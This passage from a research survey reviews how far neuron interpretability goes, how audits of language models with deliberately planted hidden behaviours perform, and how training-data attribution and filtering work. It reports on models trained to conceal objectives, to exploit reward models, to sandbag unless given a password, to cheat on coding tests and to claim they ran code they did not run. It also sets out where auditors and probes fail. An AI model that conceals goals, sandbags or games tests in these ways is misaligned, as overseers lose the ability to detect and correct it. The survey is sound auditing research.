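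Tigges and colleagues then judged what each neuron does by the parts of the network that drive it and the parts that use its output. They grouped these uses into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had only a rare second mode, for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

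AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.
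- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. Few random passages mention Colorado, so a vague description such as "western US states" might do almost as well as an exact one. Korznikov and colleagues' handicapped autoencoder scored 88% on a similar test. The 73% is more impressive because the description has to replace the neuron while the model runs. That figure covers only the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence.

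### Larger models use a smaller share of more neurons

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It capped the rise in error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

The results for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, show two trends in different directions. The totals in the second row follow from the other figures.

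| | Smallest Gemma 3 | Largest Gemma 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 270 million | 27 billion | 100-fold |
| Neurons in total | about 37,000 | about 1.33 million | 36-fold |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | down by 43% |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | 20-fold |

Explaining a single prediction requires examining 20 times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the share that can be ignored rises from 62.1% to 78.5%. At one second per neuron, going through them would take about 4 hours for a token from the smallest model and about 80 hours for one from the largest. The number of possible connections between those neurons grows faster, by up to about 400-fold.

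Researchers need to name a model's neurons only once. That work grows 36-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, but AI agents can divide it among themselves. Researchers must repeat the work of tracing how the named neurons produce an answer for each new prompt, so the growing number of neurons makes tracing difficult more than it does naming.

The number of neurons needed per token also rose with size in the three other families of single-network models (6.1-fold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite). Those three families cover narrower ranges of size. In all four families, the number grew more slowly than the model did. Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models make smaller errors, so a 2.9% increase allows them less extra error in absolute terms.

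An auditor with a narrow question may need far fewer neurons than these counts suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons divide a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. To explain why a model answered "Austin", for example, an auditor might need only the neurons that favour "Austin" over other cities, not those that keep the sentence grammatical.

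inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% in the companion paper flatters the model somewhat. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%, or 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together and keeps only as many as the 2.9% limit requires.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only text about cooking, all its neurons will seem to specialise in cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

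The paper's title claims more than its results can show. The study measured how many neurons a model needs, but a model could need 286,000 neurons for every token even if each neuron had one clear job. The group is now working on a labelling study to test the 90% directly.

### The critics, and a narrower case against superposition

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center criticized the essay most sharply. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting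 but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

Hilton's 0.01% can only be an impression, since there is no agreed unit of understanding. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because one figure is about naming parts and the other is about knowing how the parts work together. Potts's "hunch" was a fair description in October, but is less so after the November experiments. Some of those experiments came from outside Goodfire. In one of these, Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

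Cammarata conceded in reply that some people had taken his claims too far, that the essay is not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. In a summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) notes that it treats as highly speculative the most optimistic view, that readable neurons could be most of what interpretability needs.

Some of the disagreement comes from equating superposition with neurons that respond to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against this. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one as the pattern (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but this is not superposition because there are no more features than neurons.

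The reverse is also possible, with tidy neurons and superposition somewhere else. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this is the usual case: a well-trained model that is using nearly all its capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Linsefors gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
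2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
4. A Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into working parts finds fewer such parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons.

A hypothetical model shows why the second reason is plausible. It has 60 layers of 20,000 neurons, and all 1.2 million neurons write to the same stream of 5,000 numbers. That stream has room for only 5,000 directions at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. The fourth reason depends on a method that may have missed some parts.

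### From named neurons to explained behaviour

If Linsefors is right, researchers could name every neuron correctly and still have trouble working out how the neurons affect each other. The obvious method is to compare what one neuron writes to the residual stream with what a later neuron reads from it, but when many outputs overlap, some pairs will match by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these accidental connections *interference weights*. They can be large even between parts that are never active together, so a wiring diagram may include links that play no useful role. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

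The name given to a neuron depends on whether one looks at what activates it or at which words it promotes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. Reading one neuron correctly may therefore reveal little about how the model would behave without it.

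If Cammarata's 2–4% share of unexplained neurons applied to the largest Gemma 3, about 5,700 to 11,400 of the neurons needed for each token would have no explanation. They might do nothing important, but an auditor looking for a hidden tendency can't assume so. A tendency could also arise from neurons that have been explained. Neurons for "the user", "false" and "reassuring" could all have accurate names and be active both when a model writes a story about a liar and when it lies. The difference depends on how the model combines them, which happens partly in the attention heads, and a list of neurons leaves those out.

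The tests so far also provide little evidence about unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants Goodfire to try its descriptions on nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The label "Colorado" for a neuron that is active in a passage about Colorado fails this standard, even if the label is accurate. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found would pass, because it predicted mistakes that nobody would have guessed from reading the code.

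There is now fairly good evidence that most neurons have a nameable main job. This makes it easier to explain what the model does, but it doesn't show that we can. Readable neurons may be useful well before we can explain the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training.

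## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviour

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a commercial model can't tell whether there was anything to find. To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers deliberately train an unwanted behaviour, called a *planted behaviour*, into a model. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and compare the auditors' report with the known answer. Many papers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

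The planted behaviour has to appear often enough for auditors to find it, but the model shouldn't disclose it when asked. Auditors should also receive some models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise they could catch every planted model by flagging all the models they receive.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

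In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) count 52 behaviours in an open replica of the model. Each exploits a supposed flaw of reward models, as recommending chocolate for soup did in the earlier example. An auditor could discover several of these behaviours without working out the single aim behind them.

The three successes show that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. They are much weaker evidence of how often people would succeed, because all four teams examined the same model. The 75% success rate therefore reflects differences between teams, with almost no evidence of how results would vary across models. The audit also did not include harmless models designed to draw false accusations.

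### AuditBench

Human auditors are slow, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a language model that investigates on its own, which let them run each audit 16 times.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a gentler method, which shows the model only good answers, or a harsher one, which also penalises confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of preventing confession.

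The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in all but the basic version of the audit, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. They compared 13 set-ups, including these:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
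|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

*Text completion* gives the model plain text to continue, without conversation formatting. *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer. These black-box methods may work because developers train a model to keep secrets when it writes as the assistant, and that training may not carry over when it writes as someone else.

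The same three methods did not help when the auditor had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the auditor never used it. When prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool that produces good evidence on its own may not help an auditor reach the right conclusion.

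White-box tools had a similar problem. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty did more harm, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted time on them.

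But the autoencoder sometimes helped. For a model with a hidden bias against regulating AI, it raised the auditor's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, because features about AI governance led the auditor to ask about specific laws. With other tools, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

How the model was trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the gentler method of training them not to confess, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the harsher method. On the latter models, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. A detection rate from AuditBench therefore depends on how the behaviours were planted, and nobody knows which way of planting them comes closest to what happens by accident in a commercial model.

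A stronger auditor would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, especially at following up clues. But the scoring is generous, because an auditor can make nine false accusations and still succeed. Every model in the set also has something planted in it, so AuditBench can't show how often its auditors would accuse a harmless model.

### Telling underperformance from inability

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. It matters because companies test for dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors can detect sandbagging, and they included harmless models.

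A "red team" prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team confirm that they had the ability. The other three did as well as they could, although two of them had harmless oddities. A "blue team" then had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

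| Model | What it really did | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Tried its best, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Tried its best, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Tried its best, small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It accused all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one a company should release. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but reversed its correct verdict on Oak. Random guessing would get two or three models right on average. The rules may have made the estimates more extreme, since the blue team could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

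The audit of Yew shows how expectations can mislead an auditor. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original model for comparison, but they expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, so ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

A probe for deception gave the right signal on Cedar across many tests, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it. They had some reason for caution, because the probes on Baobab and Oak also responded to double negatives.

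Training worked better. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then gave it the whole test. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a science test.

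A company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to prove whether the model was hiding its ability or had never learned to use it well. In either case, it can train the model on a few solutions and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but they warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

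The study had only one blue team and two sets of five models, so it can't give reliable error rates. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and didn't accuse any harmless models. Its later failure therefore had a lot to do with how hard the red team had tried.

### Training models to report on themselves

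The simplest way to audit a model is to ask it what it is doing, but its answers may not be honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make them more honest by training GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of these, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked.

The researchers then gave the model a task with an instruction it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights only on American Airlines even when they cost far more. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. This is a surprisingly large effect for training that never mentioned hidden objectives. However, the model could read this objective in its prompt, which it couldn't do with a tendency learned in training.

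Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different planted behaviour, and trained a single *introspection adapter*, a small set of added weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the adapter to other models derived from the same original. In AuditBench, an auditor using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

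On the replica of the reward-model exploiter, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never produced a statement of the hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, though an auditor might infer that objective from the 16 behaviours.

False reports are the adapter's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours used to train the adapter, the output often describes one of them anyway. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on seven new planted behaviours. The adapter described some almost perfectly and missed others completely. For those it missed, more than 95% of its reports named a wrong behaviour.

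Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate adapter for each model instead. They compared the model's activations on its own training data with its activations on neutral prompts, and trained the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answered questions about itself. The models then gave some correct reports of each of the seven behaviours, and the rate of false reports fell by roughly half. The method needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The reports can still help someone who has the data and could read it directly, because they revealed broader misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the data alone.

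### Comparing a model with its relatives

Another approach is to look for what sets a model apart from similar ones. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one sparse dictionary of features on four open models at once. To audit a fifth model, they reconstructed its activations from these shared features, then trained a second dictionary on what the reconstruction missed.

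Wu and Che tested this by planting three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, in two models with about 7 billion weights each. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature in the leftover dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. Changing the model's activations along the leftover features stopped the behaviour entirely. An ordinary autoencoder and a method that compares two models at a time both failed, but Wu and Che tried them on only one of the two models.

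The method works best for objectives that no other model in the group shares. If all the models flatter their users, the shared features will probably capture the flattery, leaving little for the auditor to notice. Promoting an invented dessert is a very unusual objective, so six successes out of six may be weak evidence that the method can find subtler problems.

There is also a more general reason to doubt such results. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models with the versions that existed before the planting. They did the following:

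1. They ran both versions on 10,000 random pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
2. They averaged the difference between the two versions' activations over the first few tokens.
3. They translated this average into the words it favoured, and also used it to steer the model.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model put recipes into its answers to unrelated questions. An AI auditor with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

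Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its error by representing cakes whatever the prompt. The much broader training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. A method that does well on planted behaviours may therefore be detecting these traces, in which case it would do worse on a behaviour that arose naturally.

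### Better planting

One remedy is to make the training less narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary web text as planted material, their auditor could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The added text also weakened the planted belief in some models.

The method used to plant a behaviour clearly affects how easily auditors can detect it. Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same quirks by several methods, while matching how often the models showed them, and found large differences in how well white-box methods could detect them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, investigated why and found that crude planting can also make a behaviour harder to detect. They re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a tool that lists the words made most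 likely by a model's intermediate activations. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Planting that damages a model may therefore hide some evidence while leaving obvious traces elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also built a set of medical models with almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues described. Each had one bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained each model to prefer one answer over another, rather than to copy a target answer, then moved its weights part of the way back towards the original model's. They advise against mixing in chat data because it changed the style of the models' reasoning. This advice is compatible with the earlier remedy, which used ordinary web text.

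Auditors could still find some of these biases, so the traces can't explain all the successes in other studies. The racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. Black-box methods found biases much more easily when the models mentioned them in their written reasoning. There was no simple rule for correcting an audit's score. Racially biased models with better medical accuracy revealed more about their bias, while gender-biased models that were better at chat revealed less, though neither correlation establishes a cause.

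### Behaviours that nobody planted for the test

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing methods on behaviours that already exist. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 topics and tried to get the models to answer them truthfully.

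Text completion, the basis of AuditBench's best tool, was also one of the most reliable methods in Casademunt and colleagues' study. That suggests experiments with planted behaviours can help researchers choose methods, even if the detection rates don't carry over. But no method eliminated all the false answers, and the task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers already knew which subjects the models would lie about.

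Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both kinds of behaviour. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but allow only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily. Their score is

*R* = (strength of the behaviour after training a share of the weights) / (strength after training all of them)

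The method distinguished models with planted behaviours from models without them where ten kinds of trick prompt had failed to. Kane and colleagues then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

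This is encouraging, but some behaviours may be easier to learn than others. The comparison is more convincing when several models learn the same behaviour. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write as if distressed in long conversations, needed fewer weights to learn this behaviour than two similar models without the tendency. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour but does need examples of it, so the method can't find a problem nobody has thought of. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

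### What a clean audit is worth

The detection rate *d* in the earlier formula for clean audits can now have a number, and the formula can allow for false alarms. Let *f* be the chance that an audit accuses a harmless model. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden tendency is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden tendency, so *p* is 10%. If auditors detect it 75% of the time, the rate for the four human teams, they miss 25 of the 100. If they also wrongly accuse 10% of the other 900, they clear 810 of those. Of the 835 models they clear, 25, or about 3%, have the tendency.

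If auditors detect only 30% of natural tendencies, because these don't leave the traces that planting does, they miss 70. The probability after a clean audit is then 70/880, or about 8%, barely below the original 10%. The table gives results for other detection rates, with *p* and *f* still at 10%.

| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | Minder and colleagues, using traces | 1.1% |
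| 75% | Three of four human teams | 3.0% |
| 39% | Minder and colleagues, chat only | 7.0% |
| 30% | Assumed for natural tendencies | 8.0% |
| 22% | AuditBench, hardest models | 8.8% |

The 75% detection rate is very uncertain because it comes from three successes in four attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the probability that a model has the tendency after a clean audit could be anywhere from about 9% to less than 0.1%. The 10% false-alarm rate is also an assumption, and in the first phase of the sandbagging game the blue team accused every harmless model. Unlike the rule of three, this calculation depends on how likely the tendency was before the audit.

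In this example, an accusation is stronger evidence than a clean result, though far from proof. With 75% detection, auditors would accuse 165 models, of which 75 (45%) have the tendency. With 30% detection, they would accuse 120, of which 30 (25%) have it. Either percentage would justify a closer look at an accused model.

Several weak audits can be as informative as one strong audit if they fail for unrelated reasons. Five clean audits, each with a 30% detection rate, would lower the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour to about 3%, the same as one clean audit with a 75% rate. If all five miss the same kinds of behaviour, however, the last four add almost nothing. Auditors therefore have a reason to combine methods as different as chatting with a model, reading its activations and retraining it. Someone trying to deceive the auditors could push the detection rate below any figure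 in the table.

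## Studies of training data as a guide to behaviour

Auditors start from a finished model. Its developer also has the text it was trained on, and could try to predict the model's behaviour from that text. Doing this before training would catch some problems, but only if someone knows what the data contains and how it will affect the model.

### Documentation debt

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that developers of language models were accumulating *documentation debt*. Their datasets lacked proper documentation and had grown too large to document afterwards. The term adapts "technical debt", the extra work that writing software in a hurry creates later. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that documentation debt compounds over time.

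*The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte collection of text, observed that nobody who had built a dataset for very large language models had seriously documented it. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) documented one popular dataset, BookCorpus, and raised several concerns about its contents. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets hosted on the Hugging Face platform in July 2022 (28%) had any description.

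Lack of time explains only part of this. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) argues that much of the debt is intentional, because companies avoid releasing information about their data. By August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training text, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with small models or fully open ones, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training text anyone can download.

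Better descriptions of training data would be of limited help, because nobody can predict from a label such as "10% computer code" whether a model will flatter its users.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

The natural way to test whether certain training data shaped a model's behaviour is to retrain the model without that data, but this takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test of 50 training examples on a small version of GPT-2. To average out chance differences, the researchers used 50 random seeds. For each seed, they trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each without one of the examples, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

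An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. Take a "model" with a single weight *w*, trained to be as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If its error on a number *x* is (*w* − *x*)²/2, the average error is lowest when *w* is the mean, 5. To estimate what would happen without the 9:

1. Find the slope of the error on that example, which is 5 − 9 = −4.
2. Divide by the curvature of the average error, which is 1 here. A sharply curved error holds the weight in place more firmly.
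3. Divide by the number of examples, 3.

The estimated change in *w* is −4/3, which would bring it to about 3.7, but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate is poor because the 9 was a third of the data. With *n* examples, removing one that lies 4 above the mean lowers *w* by 4/(*n* − 1), and the estimate is 4/*n*, so for a million examples the two are almost identical.

For a language model, the influence of a training example *z* on an answer *q* is, up to a constant,

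∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the list of slopes of the error on *z*, one for each weight, and ∇*L*(*q*) is the same list for *q*. The table *H* holds the curvature for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries in *H*, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore use approximations. A popular one, K-FAC, builds *H* from much smaller tables, and the crudest methods ignore *H* altogether. All of them still need the slopes for every training example they score.

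The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest possible error, which is rarely true of neural networks, and it scores examples one at a time. If 100 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the fact from the group. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which tests attribution on invented facts, found that this kind of redundancy makes the methods perform worse.

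Searching for matching text is much faster. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and does so within seconds. The matches show where the model could have picked up the wording, but not whether it would have answered differently without those documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes similar wording from causal influence, and *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) found that estimated influence and similarity are not well aligned.

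### Whether the named examples are the real cause

An attribution method can produce a convincing list of training examples for any answer, so it needs to be tested on behaviour whose cause is known. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers believe it is the largest controlled study to remove grammatical patterns from training data. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not. The researchers trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences containing this pattern. Accuracy was 86% for the first model and 54%, close to guessing, for the second, so the first model had learned the rule from those sentences. The researchers then checked whether an influence function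 would have identified those sentences.

It often did, but how often depended on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the right pattern. The figure was at most 51% for "anymore" and for word order in questions, and 30% for "himself" and "herself". A simple text search scored 100% on that last pattern, presumably because it only had to match the word, but it did worse than the best influence function on most of the others.

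A training sentence may help a model learn a grammatical pattern it doesn't contain, so an influence score that ranks such a sentence highly isn't always wrong. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is right and "the boy hurt herself" is wrong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this indirect help. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential of the sentences that didn't contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This is good evidence that influence scores can identify sentences that affect what a model learns. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were trained on no more than about 100 million tokens.

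Facts were harder to trace to specific training sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in the text. They then removed the sentences they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter may have missed some phrasings, and the model may have guessed some answers from the list of candidates in the test. For the facts that did depend on the removed text, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one half and 19% mentioned both.

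So even a model's knowledge of a plain fact may not come from a small set of documents. Auditors are usually more interested in general habits, which may come from even more documents. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) studied seven habits that a version of OLMo 3 7B showed after training on 25,000 example answers. The habits included telling users that their feelings are valid, leaning liberal and refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

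For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% didn't make the model say it any less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned these habits as part of a general "assistant" character, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work will bring that character out. They used a shortened form of training, so the result may not carry over to full-scale training.

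Their methods did work when a behaviour had one clear source. In a separate experiment, they mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 19% of unrelated questions. They then used each method to pick 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose what to delete | Share of the reckless examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
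|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model read every example | 97% | 0% |

The influence function, which has the most theory behind it, barely beat random choice. Having a language model read all the data worked best, but reckless advice is easy to recognise, and this method might miss a subtler cause.

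Deleting examples may also be the wrong test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used an influence function to pick 2.5% of the examples in a training set. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting their answers had strong effects. On one set of harmful requests, a model's safety score went from 0.79 to about 0.78 after deletion or doubling, but fell as low as 0.33 when the rewritten answers complied with requests. Rewriting randomly chosen examples lowered the score to 0.35, so the choice of examples hardly mattered on this set, though it mattered more on some others.

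Part of the trouble may be that the usual formula explains one particular answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead scores training examples by their effect on a concept inside the model. Sindlinger and colleagues, summarising that work, say this finds the examples behind a trait more directly.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can skip attribution and remove the material before training. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that works in two stages:

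1. A list of keywords flags any document that contains at least two of them. This caught 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and clears those that look harmless.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the keywords. In the last stage of training, the strict version removed 9.4% of documents and the version with the classifier removed 5.0%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

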